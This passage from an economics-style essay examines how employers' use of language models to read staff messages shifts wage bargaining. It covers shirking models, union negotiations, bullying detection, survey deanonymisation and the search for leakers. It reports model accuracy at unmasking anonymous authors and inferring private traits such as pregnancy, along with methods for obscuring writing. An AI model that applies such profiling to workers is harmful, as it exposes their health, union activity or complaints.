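- *z* is a person's income when unemployed, such as benefits
- *e* is what effort costs the worker, expressed in money
- *q* is the rate at which the employer catches people who shirk
- *a* is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs
- *b* is the rate at which employees leave their jobs for other reasons, such as moving away
- *r* is the discount rate, which is higher when people care less about future income.

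The first two terms compensate employees for lost benefits and for their effort. The last term makes the job worth keeping. Someone who shirks saves *e* but risks losing the job at rate *q*, so the job has to be worth at least *e*/*q* more than unemployment. The threat of dismissal is weaker when people find new jobs quickly or expect to leave soon anyway, which is why a higher *a* or *b* raises the wage.

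Suppose *z* is 40, *e* is 10, and *a* + *b* + *r* is 1.25 a year. If *q* is 0.5, the employer takes two years on average to catch a shirker, and the last term is (10/0.5) × 1.25 = 25. If monitoring doubles *q* to 1, the term falls to 12.5. The wage then drops 17%, from 75 to 62.5, although everyone works as hard as before.

Some of this would reverse if many employers did the same. Lower wages would lead them to hire more people, so unemployed people would find jobs faster and *a* would rise. If *a* + *b* + *r* rose to 1.5, the wage would be 65. The people who found jobs as a result would be better off.

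Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that workers are identical and indifferent to risk, that each either makes an effort or doesn't, and that the employer can't judge effort from output. They also assume that being fired doesn't damage a worker's reputation. They thought the kind of unemployment they described mattered most in lower-paid, blue-collar jobs, so the model may apply less to an accountant who worries about her references.

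The employer in their model also never mistakes a hard worker for a shirker. This is a poor description of productivity scores, which could put someone like Priya last on her team. Suppose the employer wrongly dismisses hard workers at rate *f*. Effort then protects people less, and the last term becomes

*e*(*a* + *b* + *f* + *r*) / (*q* − *f*).

If *q* is 1 and *f* is 0.3, this is about 22, so most of the employer's saving disappears. Inaccurate monitoring makes the job worse without giving people much more reason to work.

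Evidence from trucking suggests that monitoring can raise pay. In *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies* (2000), the economist Thomas Hubbard studied on-board computers and concluded that such technology would probably raise the productivity and pay of workers who are hard to evaluate. Better measurement can let employers reward good work they previously couldn't see. *Digital technologies and performance incentives* (2024) similarly found that Swiss businesses using digital technologies were more likely to use performance incentives.

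Higher pay can come with longer hours, though. Monaco and Belman (2004), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Impact of Technology on the Work Lives*, found that drivers of trucks with satellite systems earned 17.6% more a year but worked 14% more hours a week. If they worked the same number of weeks as other drivers, they earned only about 3% more per hour. The longer hours explained about 60% of their extra mileage. The rest came from higher productivity, and the trucking companies kept all of the gain from it.

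Monitoring may also not raise output. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, a field experiment in an online labor market, Kala and Lyons (2025) found that monitoring had no significant average effect on performance. Workers produced less when nobody explained why monitoring had started or stopped. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, warns in *Digital Surveillance* (2025) that flawed systems can lead to poor evaluations and lower pay for some workers.

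These studies cover trucking and online tasks, which differ greatly from office chat, and they do not show what happens to wages when an employer starts to score messages. A message archive records mostly what people say about their work, unlike a satellite system that records where a truck is.

### Knowing what a group will accept

Unions try to keep their members' minimum demands secret from the employer. Suppose a company with a $50 million payroll is negotiating a one-year contract. The lowest raise its workers will accept is either 3% or 6%, and the company doesn't know which. A 3% raise would cost $1.5 million and a 6% raise would cost $3 million. If the company offers 3% and the workers strike for 6%, the strike would cost it another $4 million, and it would then have to pay the 6% anyway.

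If the company considers both possibilities equally likely, offering 3% has an expected cost of (0.5 × $1.5 million) + (0.5 × $7 million) = $4.25 million, so it offers 6%. But if messages such as "I can't miss a paycheck before Christmas" convince the company that the workers would settle for 3%, it offers 3%, and the workers get $1.5 million less.

The same information can prevent a strike. If the company believes there is only a 20% chance that workers will hold out for 6%, it will risk offering 3%, at an expected cost of $2.6 million. If it read that they were prepared to strike, it would offer 6%, and the workers would avoid weeks without pay. As with retention scores, the information hurts workers when uncertainty would have led the employer to offer more.

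In the United States, searching for this information would probably be illegal surveillance of protected activity. An employer might still come across it in a routine summary of employees' concerns.

There is little direct evidence about this mechanism. The closest research concerns how records of people's work make them easier to replace. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models a company that trains AI on records of its employees' work. The company can then produce something even if a position is empty, so its outside option improves and wages fall. Employees who understand this have a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

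An assistant trained on support agents' old messages could also weaken a strike, even if the employer learned nothing about the workers' demands. If it could answer enough customers to cut the cost of the strike from $4 million to $1 million, the company would offer 3% even at 50-50 odds, because the expected cost would fall to $2.75 million.

### When employees gain

Information can also help employees, particularly those with an abusive manager. In *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, Dunham (2026) describes tools that use language models to search emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying. Vendors include Smarsh and Global Relay. Christopher To of Rutgers University said the tools can track a manager's conduct over years and across many subordinates, including in conversations that colleagues never see.

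Language-model analysis of workplace messages could strengthen employees' complaints about managers. If a manager has sent one or two cruel messages to each of six employees over four years, each employee may think the evidence is too weak or that nobody else has the same problem. A tool that connects the messages gives all six a much stronger case. In a 2026 Harris Poll of more than 1,300 American workers, two-thirds said they had left a job because of a toxic boss, so employers that act on these complaints might also keep more staff.

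Tools that analyze employee communications miss anything said in person, and one recommendation is to use them only to decide which cases to examine first. Robert Hurley of Fordham University said that employees who don't trust their employer will see the software as an invasion of privacy. The employer also decides what to do with the results and may be reluctant to discipline a manager who brings in a lot of money.

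Records can also reveal work that managers overlook. If a language model's analysis showed how much Priya helps her teammates, and she could see it, she could use it to argue for a raise. But if only her employer had access, it could learn that she is valuable and that she has no plans to leave.

The best general argument for monitoring is that it could increase the surplus. If software raises the value of Dana's work from 130 to 140 and nothing else changes, an equal split raises her pay from 105 to 110. But if the software also records her methods so well that the company could make 25 without her, up from 10, her pay falls from 105 to 102.5, even though she produces more. With her outside option unchanged, she gains only if the software adds more to her output than to the company's profit without her.

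### What employees can do

Employees can try to obtain the same data their employer has. The drivers in the British Uber study used their legal right to request copies of their personal data, and each response typically contained 40 to 45 files. Worker Info Exchange, an organization that represents gig workers, helped them collect the data. The researchers combined it and found that most of the drivers were earning less per hour, which one driver's records could not have shown.

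In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) collected ride-hailing records from drivers for labor organizers to use in a campaign for a bill. Customers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. Ordinary employees could pool their mood or productivity scores in the same way if they had a legal right to copies.

But access to data doesn't give workers the power to change anything. Dubal and Negrón point out that when European workers received explanations of their pay, the systems changed too often for the explanations to help them predict their income. Most of them also lack the technical skills to find errors.

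Information about pay may be more useful because employees can act on it without understanding the software. Jäger, Roth and colleagues found in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* that German workers whose pay would change by 10% at another employer expected a change of only about 1%. Workers at low-paying firms tended to underestimate what they could earn elsewhere. Telling workers what similar workers earned changed their plans for job searches and pay negotiations. A 10-point increase in the pay they expected elsewhere raised their stated chance of quitting by 2.6 points, though the study did not track whether they quit.

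Pay transparency would also make selective raises harder. In the retention example with 60 offers, the company saves 600 by paying 40 people less than their colleagues. If those 40 find out and threaten to leave, the company may have to raise their pay too. But if only 20 people have offers, a company that must treat everyone equally would let those 20 leave. Transparency can therefore prevent the harm from retention scores, but also raises that would have hurt nobody.

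Some workers resist monitoring individually. Fox and co-authors (2024) analyzed interviews and Reddit posts in which workers shared complaints and technical tricks for getting around it. They thought these tactics showed ingenuity but also how poorly existing protections work. A worker who fools an activity tracker still can't see their score or negotiate over its use.

Cullen and her co-authors surveyed 1,039 American workers and showed some of them a video explaining that employers can use surveillance data to train AI. Workers who saw the video were less willing to share their knowledge, and 70% of them supported a right to sell their individual work data.

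The researchers' model suggests that this right could backfire. Suppose Dana and a colleague know the same things about billing disputes, and either one's records could train an assistant worth 20 to the company. If Dana asks for a high price, the company can buy her colleague's records instead, so neither of them can charge much. If they negotiate together, the company needs their agreement to build the assistant, so they can hold out for a share of the 20. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, which could be serious if some members' records are worth more than others'.

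Unions have already bargained over how employers use AI. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a contract that prevents studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent, according to Cullen and her co-authors. IBM's union in Japan complained that the company would not explain how AI helped it evaluate staff and decide raises. After a labor commission investigated, IBM agreed in a settlement to disclose the 40 categories of data involved, Fordham Law News reports. The union can now object to particular categories, but the list does not show how much each one affects raises.

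## What more capable models would change

IBM could list the data its evaluation tool used, but a language model can draw on anything an employee writes. Models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the top score on its index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Models of the older kind improved by 6 points a year.

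The argument that this progress favors employers runs as follows:

1. Reading every message becomes cheap.
2. Models draw more accurate conclusions from what they read.
3. Employers can combine records that used to be separate.
4. Managers can ask any question they like without buying or building a product for it.
5. Employers gain more from these changes than workers do.
6. So better models increase employers' bargaining power.

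### The cost of reading everything

Suppose 10,000 employees each send 100 messages a day, averaging 50 tokens (word fragments) per message. That is 50 million tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model can read them all for $5 a day. At $1 per million, it costs $50, or half a cent per employee.

Instructions and answers add to the bill. If the software sends each message separately with 200 tokens of instructions, the model has to process five times as much text, which raises the input cost to $25 or $250 a day. A 30-token answer to each of the million messages adds 30 million tokens of output. At the early-2026 list prices given by the website Live in the Future, that output would cost $12 a day with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, or $420 with the stronger GPT-5.2.

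Detailed analysis by a newer model costs even more. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents, for a task that also required the model to justify its answers. The documents averaged 751 words, about as long as 20 chat messages. At that rate, analyzing the company's messages in batches of 20 would cost about $1,350 a day, or 13.5 cents per employee.

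Human review roughly doubles this cost. If the software flags one message in a thousand, people check 1,000 messages a day, which costs $1,333 at two minutes per message and $40 an hour.

AI progress lowers the cost of computing but not of human review. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold. After a year at Epoch AI's rate, the $1,350 analysis would cost about $104, while the reviewers would still cost $1,333. An employer looking to save money would then have a reason to let a model do the reviewing too.

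The claim about cost is therefore true, and it was already true for a large company before 2026. Further price cuts matter mainly because they let employers use better models and analyze the same messages many times.

### What models can infer about a writer

Models are good at inferring facts that a writer never states. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer that the blogger lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns, and is about 45 to 50. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on 12 private attributes and found them faster and much more accurate than people. But the social media profiles it used were artificial and may contain clearer clues than real ones.

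Employers already have their employees' ages and addresses on file, so they have more to learn about things they wouldn't normally ask, such as illness, debt or pregnancy. If an employee writes, "No wine for me until March, and can someone else do the April trip?", a model may suggest that she is pregnant. She might instead be taking medication, but either guess could affect whether she gets the next big project.

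These results don't show that models have become equally good at reading moods. A researcher can check a guess about someone's age against a record, but has to ask the person about their mood, and the models in Li and colleagues' study did poorly when their guesses were compared with the writers' own answers. A larger archive doesn't solve the problem either, since Watanabe and Ishimaru found that more Slack messages only weakly improved estimates of what people knew. Models have become more accurate about some things, but nobody seems to have shown this for the feelings and intentions that employers most want to know about.

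### Anonymous surveys and forums

Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of suspects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The organizers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The model also identified the account behind 31% of Reddit comments. For Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, the corresponding figures were 49% and 17%.

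Success in identifying authors depended on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people about whom it reported no knowledge. Dana has published nothing, so a model is very unlikely to identify her this way from a survey comment. The risk is greater for an engineer who posts constantly on programming forums.

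Dana's employer could compare the comment with thousands of messages that have her name on them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this kind of matching in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by linking people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. Their software summarized each profile, searched for similar ones and had a model compare the closest candidates. With 1,000 candidates, it found the right account for 68% of people while keeping 90% of its answers correct. With 89,000 candidates, it found 55%. The task is easier within a company because there are fewer candidates than on the internet.

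Other features of the test make it a poor guide to surveys. The people in it had linked their two accounts publicly, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are probably easier to identify than those who try to hide. Their accounts also contained far more text than a survey comment does. In another test, on Reddit users who discuss movies, the software identified 3% of people whose two sets of posts had only one movie in common, but 48% of those with ten or more in common.

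Interview transcripts are closer to written survey answers. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues ran a web-searching agent on 33 of the transcripts. By their own manual checks, it identified nine people correctly and two incorrectly. It gave no name for the other 22.

A manager may not need to identify the exact author of an anonymous complaint. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) measures whether a paper's true author appears on a short list of suspects, because a short list is often damaging enough. On a team of eight, a manager who narrows a complaint to two people can make life unpleasant for both. The facts in a comment can narrow the list without any analysis of style. For example, only a few people in billing could have written "I've redone the Ohio invoices three times since March."

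An employer trying to identify who wrote a post on a public forum also has to consider that the writer may not work there. Suppose 1,000 anonymous posts discuss a company, and current employees wrote 100 of them. A tool names the right employee for 68 of those 100 posts and the wrong one for 8. If it also attributes 10% of the other 900 posts to an employee, that adds 90 wrong names, and only 41% of the names it gives are right.

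No published study seems to have tested whether a model can identify who wrote the answers in real staff surveys, but employers can no longer rely on removing names to keep written answers anonymous. Minimum group sizes protect averages, but they do little to hide who wrote a paragraph in their own words. An employer that wants honest comments could hire an outside firm to keep the originals and pass on only a summary.

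### Joining records

Chen and colleagues built an agent that searches public websites, starting with little more than a person's name and affiliation. It assembled personal profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, each in under ten minutes and for less than $3. An employer has richer records and already knows whose they are.

Combining records can also make a weak inference look strong. Suppose 5% of employees are looking for another job, and software notices three things about Dana: private appointments on Thursday afternoons, a reluctance to take on long projects, and a download of her old performance reviews. Each is twice as common among job seekers as among other staff. If the three are independent, the odds that she is job hunting are

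(5/95) × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 0.42,

which is a probability of about 30%. But Dana could be ill. Illness would explain the appointments, the caution about long projects and, if she is preparing a disability claim, the download. In that case the three signs are really one, and the probability is closer to 10%. A better model might think of this explanation, but her employer would then have a guess about her health.

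Pooling sensitive records also creates a security risk. According to Walla's Hebrew-language news report *אופס* (2026), Meta shut down an internal AI program in June 2026 after the private conversations and employee evaluations it had collected became accessible to all staff.

### Questions anyone can ask

Some companies already let staff query company records in ordinary language. Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* reports that OpenAI wanted both its customers and its own employees to have access to Slack messages and files from ChatGPT. OpenAI engineers have also presented an internal agent that analyzes data on request and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

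Such questions are cheap to answer. Dana's messages for a year of 250 working days come to 1.25 million tokens, so at $1 per million tokens a model could reread them all for $1.25. The answer would still have no known error rate, and asking a second model is a weak check if both make the same mistakes.

An agent that gives managers information may also give it to people who shouldn't have it. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes a criminal case in which prosecutors accuse an engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could reserve. According to court documents, he had asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which rooms hosted important meetings and where external partners usually met. The allegations are unproven.

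### Prompts and agent logs

Court documents in the same case quote questions typed into a workplace assistant, which shows that such questions can become evidence. According to Illingworth, OpenAI's documentation for business customers says that its logs capture "Work user prompts and agent responses". When an agent does a task for an employee, the log may also record which files the agent opened and what it tried to do.

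Prompts can reveal more than messages because people use assistants to think. Suppose Priya asks an assistant, "Is it normal to be on call three weeks out of four? Could I refuse?" and then decides to say nothing to her manager. Before assistants existed, her complaint would have left no trace, but now a search for unhappy engineers could find it.

Prompt logs can undo the anonymity of a survey. If an employee asks the company's assistant to improve a survey comment before submitting it, the log contains the comment and the employee's account name. The employer could identify the employee with an ordinary text search for the comment.

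Agents also make activity records harder to interpret. If Marcus's agent sends 200 reminders overnight, a message count will make him look more hardworking than he is. The Meta plaintiffs' allegations about "second brain" agents suggest that employers may treat the agents as evidence of how replaceable people are.

### Searching for leakers

OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to look for employees who talk to the press. When an article about the company appears, its security team gives the text to the model, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The model looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Information reported this, citing one unnamed person. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone.

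There seems to be no confirmed case of a company catching a leaker this way. The recording device case isn't an example, because OpenAI used its models to identify the device after finding it, according to *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026).

A search like this is probably better at finding who could have leaked something than who did. If 40 people received a memo and one person leaked it, a complete list of recipients includes at least 39 innocent people. The leaker might not be on the list, because a recipient may have described the memo to a colleague. A company that reads all 40 people's private messages will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the leak. In the United States, a leak about pay or staffing may also be protected activity, so looking for the leaker could raise the same legal problem as searching for union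 organizers.

### Errors that better models can't fix

Some of the errors in earlier tests came from weak models, and others came from information that was missing.

| Cause of error | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, as in Dana's joke | Mostly, if it can read the whole conversation |
| Unfamiliar dialect or second-language phrasing | Probably in part, but someone has to test it |
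| A joke that refers to something said at lunch | Only if the employer also records lunch |
| A feeling nobody wrote down | No |
| A decision nobody has made | No |

When a tool lacks context, employers have a reason to collect more data. If the tool misreads jokes, for example, its vendor can suggest transcribing every meeting, and doing so would often make the tool more accurate.

Events that are still undecided limit how accurate any forecast can be. Suppose 100 employees would each leave if a particular competitor offered them a job, and each has a 30% chance of getting an offer this year. The best possible model would give each of them a 30% risk of leaving. If it flagged all 100, about 30 would leave, so its precision would be about 30%. It couldn't pick out those 30 in January because the competitor wouldn't have chosen them yet. A vendor that claims 95% precision for such people is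 either wrong or using information from after the offers were made.

### Does accuracy protect employees?

More accurate models would help employees whom a productivity score wrongly ranks last, but not those whose employer is looking for information it should leave alone. Suppose 20 people in a company of 1,000 are organizing a union. An older tool identifies 10 of them and wrongly flags 39 other employees, while a newer one identifies 18 and wrongly flags 2. The newer tool wrongly flags 37 fewer people but exposes eight more organizers, which could be enough to stop the campaign.

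If the 20 people were sending threats, both changes would be improvements. Whether accuracy reduces harm depends on what the employer is looking for and what it does with the results. One argument against some of these tools, made in the preamble to the EU's AI Act among other places, is that they are unreliable. Better models weaken that argument but not the Act's other reason, the imbalance of power at work.

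Accurate reading also doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Illingworth describes a case at a BT call center in Dundee, where the company went through three months of Teams chat after one report of misuse. BT fired two employees over what they had written. Both won unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553. The managers had the employees' actual words, but the judge found that the managers "had approached matters with a completely closed mind". A better summary of the messages would probably not have changed the outcome.

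### When models write the messages

Employees can use models to make their messages less revealing. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 600 emails from a game in which people and models wrote as a human resources officer, for instance to refuse a new employee a private office. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, the emails became more formal and empathetic.

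A writing assistant that evened out the tone of employees' messages would flatten a mood chart. Suppose a tool scores tone from 0 to 100, and the assistant moves every message 90% of the way toward a score of 80. Dana's angry message would go from 20 to 74, and a contented colleague's from 70 to 79. The difference between them would shrink from 50 points to 5, which ordinary scoring errors could easily hide.

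If models increasingly read workplace email, people who write in the style that models rate highly may have an advantage, which would give employees another reason to let assistants write for them. In the email-writing game, which GPT-4o judged, 23.5% of the human emails passed, compared with about half of those by the best models, and rewriting often helped the human ones. Stronger judging models also gave more similar verdicts on which emails were good. GPT-4o is long out of date and the emails concerned delicate situations, so the results may not apply to routine chat.

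Rewriting hides tone better than it hides facts. "I appreciate the team's efforts, though this is the third reorganization to delay our invoices" is polite, but a model asked to find complaints will still find one. Desai and colleagues likewise found that rewriting only partly protected writers from identification, because clues in the content survived. More specialized defenses may do better. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a method of altering text that reduced open models' accuracy at inferring personal traits to below 5%. Only part of the method works against closed models, but that part still reduced their accuracy substantially.

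If Dana uses her employer's AI assistant to soften an angry message, her colleague receives the calm version, but the angry draft may remain in the prompt log. If she uses her own assistant, her employer may still be able to tell that AI worded the message. Fable 5.2 recognized the wording as AI-written in 81% of cases where a person had supplied the ideas and a model the wording.

### What workers gain, and what automation takes away

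The claim that employers gain more than workers is the hardest to defend, because workers can use models too. Dana can give her contract to a model on her own phone and ask whether she is owed overtime. She can also have it compare her pay with the pay in 30 job advertisements and help her ask for a raise. A large company already employs lawyers and buys salary data, so it learns less from a model about employment law and pay. Workers start out knowing much less, as Jäger and colleagues' finding about German workers' mistaken beliefs suggests.

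The legal help that employees get from models has limits. A woman without a lawyer, whose first language is Greek, used ChatGPT to write her witness statement for a sexual harassment case in London. The other side objected to her using it, according to Illingworth. Models can also give bad legal advice, and an employee who relies on it may lose more than a company that makes the same mistake.

More importantly, Dana's model lacks access to information that her employer's model has. It can tell her what billing staff earn in Ohio, but not whether her manager has approval to pay her more. The employer's model can read what she tells her friends about moving away. So better models may well help workers more with public information, such as law and market pay, and employers more with private information about particular people. Which matters more will vary by job. A specialist with several possible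 employers gains a lot from knowing her market value, while someone with only one employer nearby gains little.

Automation could weaken workers even if nobody reads their messages. If a model can correct invoices nearly as well as Dana, her employer loses less when she leaves, and she has less to bargain with. A ban on message analysis would not prevent this, and a fall in pay after a company adopts AI would not show that surveillance caused it. To separate the effects of automation and surveillance, a researcher could study a company that gives the same invoice software to all its offices but introduces message analysis in a randomly chosen half, and compare raises between the two groups.
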